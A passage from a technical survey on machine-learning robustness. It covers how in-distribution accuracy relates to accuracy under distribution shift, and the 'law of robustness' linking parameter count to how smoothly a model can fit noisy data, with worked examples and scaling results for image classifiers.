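The full version of the model also moves the average pictures in a random direction. This pushes classifiers off the line, but only slightly when *d* is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given set of weights. If the random movement is half as large as the new spread, a classifier's probit is within 0.14 of the line with 95% probability for *d* = 100, and within 0.004 for *d* = 100,000. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbour classifiers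 also followed the line in a simulation with 100,000 dimensions.

The proof requires that the direction of the shift does not depend on the model's weights. An adversary who knows the weights can choose the most damaging direction, so in-distribution accuracy may be a poor predictor of robust accuracy. Pretraining can also break this condition, but in a way that helps the model, if the extra data contain information about the shift.

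The line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data also depends on noise growing by the same factor in every feature. Suppose one classifier uses only an animal's outline, with a signal of 2 and a spread of 1, and another uses only its fur texture, with a signal of 0.2 and a spread of 0.1. Both have a signal-to-spread ratio of 2 and an accuracy of 97.7%. If a new camera multiplies both spreads by 1.25, both accuracies fall to 94.5%.

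If the camera instead adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to both features, the outline's spread becomes √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 and the texture's becomes √(0.1² + 0.75²) = 0.76. The classifier that uses the outline still gets 94.5%, while the one that uses the texture gets only about 60%. ID accuracy could not have predicted this difference, because it was identical for both classifiers.

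Miller and colleagues found that ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes classifiers more robust in this kind of setting. That makes sense, because a classifier needs large weights to use a faint feature.

Miller and colleagues tested the idea on real pictures by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when it varied in the same way as the pictures themselves. This supports the explanation, but the theoretical model is far simpler than real photographs, and they say it does not fully explain why accuracies fall on a line with fog but not with plain noise.

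### The same accuracy at one hospital, but not at the next

Camelyon17 is a collection of small images of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients. A model has to decide whether each image contains tumour tissue. The OOD test uses images from a hospital that is not in the training data, and hospitals stain and scan their slides differently.

Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on this dataset. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed this variation, but strong random alterations of the training images reduced it.

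Some of the variation may come from the test set, which contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests because images from the same slide look alike. When Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few pictures, OOD accuracy varied more.

Research on newer models suggests another cause. Pathologists now often build on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tissue images and then adapted to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that all strongly encode which hospital an image came from. The hospital was easier to predict from the models' internal features than the type of cancer was.

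*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of analysis into a benchmark called PathoROB. Its robustness index measures whether images that a model represents similarly tend to show the same biology or come from the same hospital. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) applied the index to ten models, which scored from 0.01 to 0.86 on the part of the benchmark drawn from Camelyon data.

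Clustering the images by the internal features of Phikon-v2, one of the weaker models, produced groups that matched the hospitals fairly well but had no relation to whether the tissue contained a tumour. The agreement scores were 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tumour, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These scores don't measure accuracy on new data, but if a model's features carry so much information about the hospital, two classifiers built on them could do equally well at familiar hospitals while relying on that information to very different degrees.

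### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* compared many network designs and found no dataset on which out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for that pattern within single networks in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*.

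They took ten copies of a DenseNet-121 network, each trained on Camelyon17 from a different random starting point. They then retrained only the last layer of each copy, using ten new random starts and one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every copy, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. But the differences in ID accuracy were small, and some of the patterns were visible only in enlarged plots.

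To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained groups of 24 last layers together and penalised them for relying on the same features. This made the trade-off much clearer. For some of the networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

They also showed how a study could miss the downward trend. When they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical strip, with nearly equal ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies, as in the earlier study.

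Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, this time with standard training methods. One was Waterbirds, which shows birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the species. On this dataset, ID and OOD accuracy often peaked at different points in training.

A spurious cue is enough to raise accuracy on familiar data while lowering it on new data. Recognising raccoons by the stream beside them raises accuracy at the old cameras, but it causes errors at the new cameras if deer stand beside the streams there. Teney and colleagues prove that this can happen even in linear regression, where adding a spurious feature reduces the in-distribution error and increases the out-of-distribution error if the feature's relation to the answer changes enough.

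Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues warn that where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, this discards the versions that would do best on new data. It can also hide this trend from researchers. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark study that tuned every method for ID accuracy and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Its models all had ID accuracies of 98% to 99%, so the study was unlikely to find a correlation even if one existed.

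Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how common inverse patterns are. The trade-off also depends on the method used. Methods that build in knowledge about Camelyon17 beat both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments. Likewise, when Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned their ten pathology models to ignore differences in staining and scanning, both the robustness index and the average score on 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks rose for every model.

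### Wrong labels that a model memorises

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to sort handwritten digits into those below five and the rest. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, mislabelled some of them, and trained the networks until they fitted every training example. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when many were.

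They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images, after creating an artificial link between a picture's region and its label. The results depended on whether the labels contained errors and whether the networks had memorised them:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every example | Positive |
| Label noise with probability 0.5 | Every example | Negative |
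| Label noise with probability 0.5 | Not every example | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |

Some of the networks that did not memorise the errors had stopped training early, and others had narrower layers. A larger network's ability to fit all its training data could therefore be a disadvantage when many labels are wrong.

Wrong labels do damage by making a model rely on nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task. To fit a deer picture labelled "raccoon", a model has to use something peculiar to that picture, such as the leaves in one corner. Each wrong label can add a little weight to such details. The effect may be small on familiar pictures, but a shift in the data can change many of the details in the same direction, so their effects add up.

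Suppose a linear classifier gives a picture a score of 1, and any positive score is correct. A shift then lowers every nuisance feature by 0.5. If the classifier puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 10 such features, the score falls to 0.5 and the answer is still correct. With 100 such features, the score falls to −4 and the answer is wrong. Sanyal and colleagues prove more generally that the guaranteed out-of-distribution error grows with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses.

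In a simulation with linear classifiers, larger training sets from the same source always raised ID accuracy, but they lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. The satellite experiment used an extreme amount of label noise and an artificial spurious cue, so it shows that the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can reverse, but not how often it does.

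### Downward trends inside an upward one

Models with higher ID accuracy can do better on an OOD test set as a whole but worse on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, then used a program to search the OOD test set for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

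One of the datasets was Terra Incognita, Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures. Across all pictures from a new location, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89. On a selected subset of up to 1,000 pictures, about 16% of the total, it was −0.77. The selected bobcat pictures included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the pictures left out were more like the training data, showing the animal in the centre and in daylight.

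For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset that made up 77% of the images. This can happen if the gains on the remaining images are large. For example, if one more point of ID accuracy came with a loss of 0.1 points on three quarters of the images and a gain of 2 points on the rest, average OOD accuracy would still rise by about 0.4 points.

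Because a search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, the study chose the examples using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The correlation stayed negative, though weaker, when the two groups had different network designs. Random subsets kept the positive trend. On the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so the selected examples were not just the hardest ones. The largest selected subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below covered 77% of the X-rays but only 6% of PACS, a dataset of photographs and drawings.

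Salaudeen and colleagues found a positive overall trend even on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found no clear line. The pattern therefore depends on which models the researcher includes as well as on the data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many of the neat upward trends come from tests too mild to lower the accuracy of models that rely on spurious cues. If raccoons also appear beside streams at the new cameras, relying on the stream helps on both tests, and the benchmark cannot reveal the problem. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the spurious relation must reverse or become much weaker in the new data for a test to be useful. A benchmark that meets this condition should not show a strong upward trend.

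### Tests on newer models

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026), a camera-trap study, offers a practical check on the finding about same-source data. Fergus fine-tuned an openly available classifier to recognise British animals and tested it on 20,212 photographs from a separate citizen-science project. Increasing the training set from 4,270 to 42,719 pictures raised the in-distribution (ID) score, an average over species on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.990 to 0.993. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was 88.7% with the smaller set and 87.9% with the larger one, a difference no bigger than the variation between training runs. The ID score was already near its maximum, so more pictures of the same kind could hardly move the model along a line relating ID to OOD performance.

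Fergus also applied the same recipe to a newer base model. The ID score barely changed, at 0.994, but OOD accuracy rose from 87.9% to 90.3%, which looks like a larger gain than ID accuracy predicts. The gain disappeared on 1,850 photographs from contributors whose pictures showed no overlap with the training archive, where the two versions scored 90.3% and 90.4%. The subset is too small to rule out a difference of a point or two. The newer model also received larger input pictures, so different pretraining is not the only possible reason for the gain.

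Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text, can often label pictures without training on the dataset in question. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested such models on their selected subsets, the correlations between ID and OOD accuracy were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution against reading this as robustness, because both test sets may be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in the training data. The distinction between ID and OOD therefore no longer means the same thing.

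Some evidence suggests that a second measurement can improve on ID accuracy as a predictor. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on three multi-step tasks and measured grounding, meaning how well each step was based on what was visible. Among pairs of models within one point of each other in accuracy, the one with the better grounding score lost 4% to 7% less on new data. After controlling for accuracy, grounding had a correlation of 0.68 with how well a model held up. The result is promising but not yet established, because the study covered only eight models.

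Some language model studies now control for the upward trend. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether a model that does well on one OOD test also does well on another. Better ID performance would probably raise both scores, so the paper subtracts the part of each score that ID performance predicts before comparing them.

### What better generalisation can promise

Among models trained on the same data, the one with the highest ID accuracy will usually also have the highest OOD accuracy after a mild natural shift. The evidence for this covers thousands of models and several kinds of data. In this sense, the claim that better generalisation makes a model robust is reasonable. Biologists choosing a classifier for similar cameras nearby, without labelled pictures from them, should probably pick the one with the highest ID accuracy.

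The claim is wrong if it means that such a model is more accurate on new data than its ID accuracy predicts, because ordinary improvements in ID accuracy only move a model along the line.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy on new data under every shift, since relying on spurious cues can also raise ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues themselves reject the idea that researchers should work only on ID accuracy, and Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions.

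The biologists can check this by keeping a few cameras out of training and labelling some of the pictures those cameras take. If the candidate classifiers rank the same way on those pictures as on the ID test, ID accuracy is probably a good guide for similar locations. If they do not, as with the models that all scored 95% on Camelyon17, it is better to choose a classifier by its accuracy on the pictures from the held-out cameras.

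## Why fitting data smoothly takes more parameters

In-distribution accuracy may be a poor guide to robust accuracy, because an adversary can tailor each change in the input to the model. How much harm a small change can do depends on how steeply the model's output changes with its input. In theory, a model needs more parameters to fit the data smoothly than to fit it at all.

The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a function *f* has Lipschitz constant *L*, any two inputs *x* and *x′* satisfy

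|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x′*‖

where ‖*x* − *x′*‖ is the distance between them. Suppose a model answers "deer" when its output is positive and "raccoon" when it is negative. If its output for a deer picture is +1 and *L* is 2, an adversary has to move the picture by at least 0.5 to bring the output down to 0. If *L* is 20, a move of 0.05 may be enough. A function with a small Lipschitz constant is smooth, and a smooth model that fits its training pictures resists small perturbations of all of them.

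### One neuron for each example

Fitting *n* examples exactly means satisfying *n* equations, which normally takes about *n* parameters. Many networks have far more than that. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) conjectures that a network needs the extra parameters to fit the data smoothly.

The analysis covers networks with two layers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the *d* numbers that describe an input by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function called the activation. The second layer combines the neurons' outputs into one number. A network with *k* neurons has roughly *kd* parameters.

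Earlier work had shown that about *n*/*d* neurons, one for every *d* examples, can memorise any set of labels. According to the conjecture, any two-layer network with *k* neurons that fits random data has a Lipschitz constant of at least *c*√(*n*/*k*), where *c* is a fixed number. With *n*/*d* neurons, this lower bound is of order √*d*. To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing with *d*, the network would need about *n* neurons, one for each example, which is about *d* times as many.

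Bubeck and colleagues also trained networks on random data and recorded the steepest slope at randomly drawn points, as a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant. With *n* neurons, this slope stayed roughly constant as *d* grew, but with 10*n*/*d* neurons it rose roughly in proportion to √*d*. They could prove the conjecture only in special cases, such as when there are about as many examples as dimensions.

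### The universal law

A year later, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result for almost any kind of model, including deep networks. Suppose a model with *p* parameters fits *n* noisy examples in *d* dimensions, and its mean squared error on them is below the noise level *σ*² by a margin *ε*. Then, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

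Lip(*f*) ≥ (*ε*/*σ*) · √(*nd*/*p*)

With high probability over the random choice of examples, this holds simultaneously for every function the parameters can represent, so no training method can produce an exception. The law rests on three assumptions.

**Label noise.** The labels must contain some randomness that the inputs do not explain, as when two biologists label the same blurred animal differently. The noise level *σ*² is the mean squared error of the best possible predictor. A model's training error can fall below *σ*² only if the model fits some of the noise. Without noise, the true rule might be smooth and simple, and a small model could express it perfectly.

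**Isoperimetry.** This is a property of the inputs. It means that every smooth function is almost constant over most of the data. In symbols, any bounded function with Lipschitz constant *L* must satisfy

P(|*f*(*x*) − average of *f*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−*dt*² / (2*cL*²))

where *c* is a constant that depends on the data. Points spread evenly over a sphere have this property when *d* is large. On a sphere of radius 1, a point's first coordinate can be anything from −1 to 1, but its typical size is about 1/√*d*, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. The theorem also covers mixtures, such as a separate cloud of pictures for each species.

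Fitting data smoothly takes more parameters only if the parameters are not astronomically large and a small change to them changes the function only slightly. Otherwise one parameter could replace millions, because its value could select a function from an enormous list. Bubeck and Sellke construct such a network with three layers and one adjustable parameter. For random labels, some value of that parameter almost always gives a function that fits at least three quarters of the examples, with a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on the number of examples.

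The original conjecture allowed weights of any size, so the universal law did not settle it. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for activation functions made of straight pieces. The most common is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function along a flat surface, and creases along different surfaces cannot cancel each other out. If the slope must stay between −*L* and *L*, it can change by at most 2*L* at any crease. A smooth function therefore has only gentle creases, however large the network's weights are, so large weights give it no extra freedom. The argument does not work for smooth activations, for which the conjecture remains open in most cases.

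### Why a small model cannot fit noise smoothly

The proof starts with a single function, fixed before anyone draws the data. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. To fit the labels, the function has to equal +1 on about half of the examples and −1 on the other half. But isoperimetry makes a smooth function almost constant, so at least one of these values has probability at most about exp(−*d*/*L*²), and the chance that the function fits all *n* examples is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²).

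Each setting of a model's parameters gives a different function, so a model with *p* adjustable parameters has many chances to fit the data. There are infinitely many settings, but neighbouring ones give almost the same function, so a finite grid is enough to represent them all. If the grid has 1,000 values for each parameter, it contains 1,000^*p* functions, or about exp(6.9*p*). In general, if the grid contains *N* functions, log *N* is about *p* times a logarithmic factor.

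The chance that any of the *N* functions fits is at most *N* times the chance for one:

*N* · exp(−*nd*/*L*²) = exp(ln *N* − *nd*/*L*²)

This is close to zero unless ln *N* is at least about *nd*/*L*². Since ln *N* is roughly *p*, a fit requires *p* to be at least about *nd*/*L*², or equivalently *L* to be at least about √(*nd*/*p*).

Real labels are partly predictable, so in the full proof Bubeck and Sellke split each label into a predictable part and noise. If a model's error is below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise. They then apply the same counting argument to that correlation.

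### How many parameters are enough

A simple construction shows that about *nd* parameters suffice. Place a bump at each training example *xᵢ*, with a height equal to the label *yᵢ*, and add up the bumps:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *yᵢ* · *g*(‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖)

The function *g* is a radial basis function, meaning that it depends only on the distance from a centre. It falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so no bump reaches another training example. The sum fits every label exactly, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with *n* or *d*. Specifying the sum takes *d* coordinates and a label for each example, or *n*(*d* + 1) numbers in total.

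A model with fewer parameters can store a shortened version of each example that has only *p*/*n* coordinates. The shortened examples lie closer together, so the bumps must be narrower and steeper. The resulting Lipschitz constant is of order √(*nd*/*p*), which matches the law.

As an illustration, take 60,000 examples with an effective dimension of 100, so that *nd* is 6 million. With constants and logarithms ignored, the law gives these values:

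| Parameters | Parameters per example | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant | Perturbation that a fitted example is sure to withstand, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 600,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 6 million | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the Lipschitz constant takes four times as many parameters, but beyond about 6 million, extra parameters make little difference. Two random examples are about 1.4 apart, so if their labels are +1 and −1, the output of a model that fits both exactly has to change by 2 over that distance. Its Lipschitz constant therefore can't be much below 1.4, however many parameters it has.

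This table ignores constants that make a large difference. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. For Gaussian data and the smallest model in the table, the resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.01, far below the 1.4 that any exact fit needs anyway. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so this weak bound does not mean that a small model can be smooth. But the law is a better guide to how the required size grows with *n* and *d* than to the exact number of parameters a particular dataset needs.

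### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless tried the formula on real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST contains 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. In earlier experiments by Madry and others, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

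Comparing this with the law requires a value for *d*. The number of pixels is too high, because digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives an *nd* of roughly 1 million to 10 million, which overlaps with the range in the experiments. The classical rule of one parameter per example would give only tens of thousands of parameters.

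ImageNet has 14 million pictures with about 200,000 numbers each, and "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" assumes that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than 200,000. The law then requires at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The networks that researchers had trained to be robust on ImageNet at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so robust ImageNet models may not have existed yet simply because the networks were too small.

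The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Bubeck and Sellke point out themselves:

- Nobody knows the right effective dimension. One study that they cite puts it at about 40 for ImageNet, which would reduce the requirement to about 560 million parameters, well within the range of existing networks. They note, however, that data confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions.
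- The noise level is also uncertain. They suggest using the ordinary test error of a reasonably good model, which is a few percent on MNIST.
- The law is about training error and the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiments measured robust accuracy on new pictures.
- The law measures perturbations by their overall length, whereas the experiments limited the change to each pixel.

The estimate also depends on the number of pictures. It is based on the full ImageNet collection of 14 million, but researchers usually test robustness on the 1,000-class part, which has only about 1.3 million training pictures. Using that number would lower the estimate about tenfold. The MNIST figures are encouraging, but the ImageNet estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

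### Data without isoperimetry

Real photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops this assumption and requires only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. A smooth function can then vary more across the data. In the proof, the chance that one function fits random labels becomes about exp(−*n*/*L*²), without the factor *d* in the exponent, so the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls from √(*nd*/*p*) to √(*n*/*p*).

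Under this weaker bound, a smooth fit might need only about *n* parameters. The bound has to hold for every bounded dataset, including easy ones, so it does not show that *n* parameters are enough for photographs. Wu and colleagues point out that networks with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. But that is 20 parameters per image, which would also agree with the original law if the effective dimension were about 20.

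They also prove a lower bound that holds for any number of parameters. Any function that fits *n* examples in *d* dimensions below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order *n*^(1/*d*). When many examples share a bounded space, some have close neighbours with different noisy labels, and the function has to be steep between them. Ignoring constants, the bound for 60,000 examples is 245 in 2 dimensions, 3 in 10 dimensions and 1.1 in 100 dimensions. The bound therefore matters mainly when the data have few dimensions or the dataset is enormous.

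Wu and colleagues conclude that too much data can hurt robustness, and suggest that developers might sometimes reduce the training set. That advice seems doubtful, because the bound applies only to models that fit the noise, and a developer with more data can stop training before the model does so.

Other researchers have kept some form of isoperimetry but relaxed it. Peter shows that the rate √(*nd*/*p*) survives four changes to the assumptions:

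- Extreme values may be more common than in Gaussian data. The proof then works only for models with at most about 16 parameters per example, and Peter shows that some limit of this kind is necessary.
- The data may be a mixture of groups that are spread out to different degrees. The bound then depends on the average spread of the groups instead of the worst one.
- The model may have several outputs, as a classifier with many species does. A bound on the combined steepness of all the outputs does not weaken as their number grows.
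- Each input may depend on the one before it, as in a burst of pictures from one camera, as long as the noise in the labels remains independent.

### What extra parameters do not guarantee

The law sets a minimum size for a smooth fit, but a model above that size can still be steep. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) show this for two simplified kinds of network in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*. They measure sensitivity, the slope at a new test input multiplied by the length of that input. They call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows.

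One of them is the random features model, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the second. For many common activations, its sensitivity is at least of order *n*^(1/6) however many neurons it has, so it isn't robust even with more parameters than the law requires.

The other is the neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a network whose weights stay close to their starting values during training. If the activation gives the same output for a number and its negative, this model's sensitivity is of order √(*nd*/*p*), so it becomes robust once it has enough parameters. Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can therefore differ greatly in robustness because of their design.

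Training a large network and then distilling it, which means training a small network to imitate it, does little to avoid the law. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation can improve the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network.

Another method is pruning, which removes most of the connections. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) proves a version of the law with an effective parameter count, which is the number of remaining parameters plus the amount of information that the choice of connections carries about the training data. If the developer chooses the connections after training, that choice can store information about the labels, so the effective parameter count may be larger than the number of remaining parameters.

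**Stopping early.** The law applies only to models that fit the data below the noise level, so a model that learns what deer generally look like and ignores the mislabelled pictures can be both small and smooth. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping helped adversarially trained networks. Very small models cannot fit the data below the noise level at all. Peter proves that doing so by a margin *ε* takes at least on the order of *nε*² parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

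A Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, objects that a function could be flat almost everywhere but very steep in a tiny region where no real input falls. Such a function would have a huge Lipschitz constant but be robust in practice.

Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that the law cannot hold for the average slope, because some functions fit the data with an extremely small average squared slope. A large Lipschitz constant should therefore not be treated as proof that a model is fragile. However, the trade-off does extend to the average slope in at least some simplified networks. Dohmatob proves that when random features models of limited width memorise noisy data, their average slope is at least of order √*n*, up to logarithmic factors. For neural tangent kernel models with *k* neurons, the bound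 is of order √(*n*/*k*).

**Accuracy on new data.** The sum of bumps is smooth and fits every training label, but it can't classify new points. A new random point on the sphere is about 1.4 from every training example, which puts it outside every bump, so the output is 0. Smoothness ensures that similar inputs get similar outputs, but not that those outputs are correct.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes the gap between training and new data explicit. If an adversary can move each input by a distance *ρ*, a model with ordinary training error *R* has a training error under attack of at most (√*R* + *Lρ*)². On new data, the error under attack is at least the noise level *σ*², because nobody can predict the noise.

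For example, let the noise level be 0.25, the training error 0.04, *L* = 2 and *ρ* = 0.05. The error under attack is then at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09 on the training data, but at least 0.25 on new data. The model looks robust on its training examples partly because it has memorised their noise.

Bubeck and Sellke described the relation between training error, smoothness and robust error on new data as an open problem. More and colleagues make some progress on it. For all smooth functions together, their bound on the Lipschitz constant has the same order, *n*^(1/*d*), as Wu and colleagues' bound. For functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on how far the adversary may move the inputs. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, which enters only with an extra assumption such as isoperimetry.

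### A version for classifiers

A classifier returns a category, so its output jumps at the boundary between two categories and has no finite Lipschitz constant. The scores used to choose the category can be smooth, but their Lipschitz constant can be lowered without making the classifier more robust. Dividing every score by 1,000 also divides the constant by 1,000, but the same category still has the highest score, so an adversary has to change the input by as much as before.

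*The Price of Robustness* therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. Class stability does not depend on the scale of the scores, and because it is an average over the data, it largely avoids Dohmatob's objection about steep regions that no input reaches.

The main theorem covers a finite set of classifiers. The logarithm of the set's size, *p*, is roughly the number of parameters. If a classifier in the set fits the training labels better than any classifier in the set can fit new data, its class stability is at most of order √(*p*/(*nd*)), assuming isoperimetry and a high dimension. In the example with 60,000 pictures and 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, this limit is about 0.1 for 60,000 parameters and about 1 for 6 million, so high stability again takes about *nd* parameters.

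The paper proves a similar result for networks with continuously adjustable parameters, using a different measure. This measure is the average margin between the scores divided by the Lipschitz constant of the scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it either.

The proofs also show that, for a given number of parameters, a set of more stable classifiers has less capacity to fit random labels, so training accuracy is a better guide to ID accuracy. This may help explain why very large networks can generalise well, since stable ones are less flexible than their parameter counts suggest.

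It is still unknown whether enough parameters and a suitable training method would make a classifier stable. In the paper's experiments, wider networks were more stable but also more accurate on test data, so the results do not separate the effect of size from the effect of accuracy.

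## What model size does in trained image classifiers

The law of robustness implies that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth fit. In experiments on trained classifiers, extra parameters have raised robustness, lowered it or made no difference, depending mostly on the training method and what the test measured.

### Size under ordinary training

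*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that an ImageNet classifier's basic design mattered more than its size for resisting adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which also studied ImageNet classifiers, found that robustness rose steadily with size only when the networks had adversarial training.

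Newer results look more favourable to size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and fitted a line to their average attack success rates:

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

The expected attack success rate falls by 13.4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, or about 4 points with each doubling. The line gives 42% for 25 million parameters, 29% for 250 million and 15% for 2.5 billion. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since the line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters.

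**The fit only partly controls for accuracy.** The attack success rate is the share of images that a model first classifies correctly and then gets wrong after the change, so images it already misclassified don't count against it. (For two of the six kinds of test, Zimmerli and colleagues estimated this rate from average accuracies.) But a more accurate model probably also has higher confidence on the images it gets right, so it may take a larger change to cause an error. The fit has no term for clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), so it cannot separate this effect from the effect of size.

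Published results for individual models allow a rough check. Each row of this table compares a smaller and a larger model with the same design and training data. The attack success rates are averages over the six kinds of test.

| Models | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Actual change | Change expected from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-32 | 88 and 307 | 81.2% and 81.0% | 40.8% and 39.7% | −1.1 points | −7.2 points |
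| BEiT-B and BEiT-L | 86 and 307 | 84.5% and 87.2% | 28.6% and 21.0% | −7.6 points | −7.4 points |
| DINOv2-S and DINOv2-L | 23 and 306 | 80.9% and 86.2% | 32.6% and 12.6% | −20.0 points | −15.1 points |

The attack success rate fell by at least as much as the fit predicts in the two pairs where the larger model was also more accurate, but it hardly fell in the pair with equal accuracy. Three pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that much of the apparent benefit of size comes with higher accuracy.

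Models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely in robustness. ResNet-50 and DINOv2-S are similar in size and have clean accuracies of 80% to 81%, but the attack success rate is 47.5% for ResNet-50 and 32.6% for DINOv2-S. SigLIP-SO400, with 878 million parameters and about the same clean accuracy, has a rate of only 18.9%. It is far larger than ResNet-50, but it was also trained on 22 billion images, compared with 1.2 million for ResNet-50.

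Larger models in the study generally had more training data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues included the number of training images in the fit, a tenfold increase in parameters was still associated with a gain of 12.5 points, compared with only 0.5 for a tenfold increase in images. The fit did not account for data quality, network design or training method, which they conclude matter more than raw scale.

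The tests are not adversarial in the sense of using the model's parameters to search for a damaging perturbation. The six kinds of test are random changes to colour and brightness, two sets of geometric patterns laid over the picture, objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds, standard corruptions such as fog and blur, and artistic renditions from ImageNet-R. Most are synthetic corruptions, but ImageNet-R is a natural shift. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so the fit does not predict robust accuracy.

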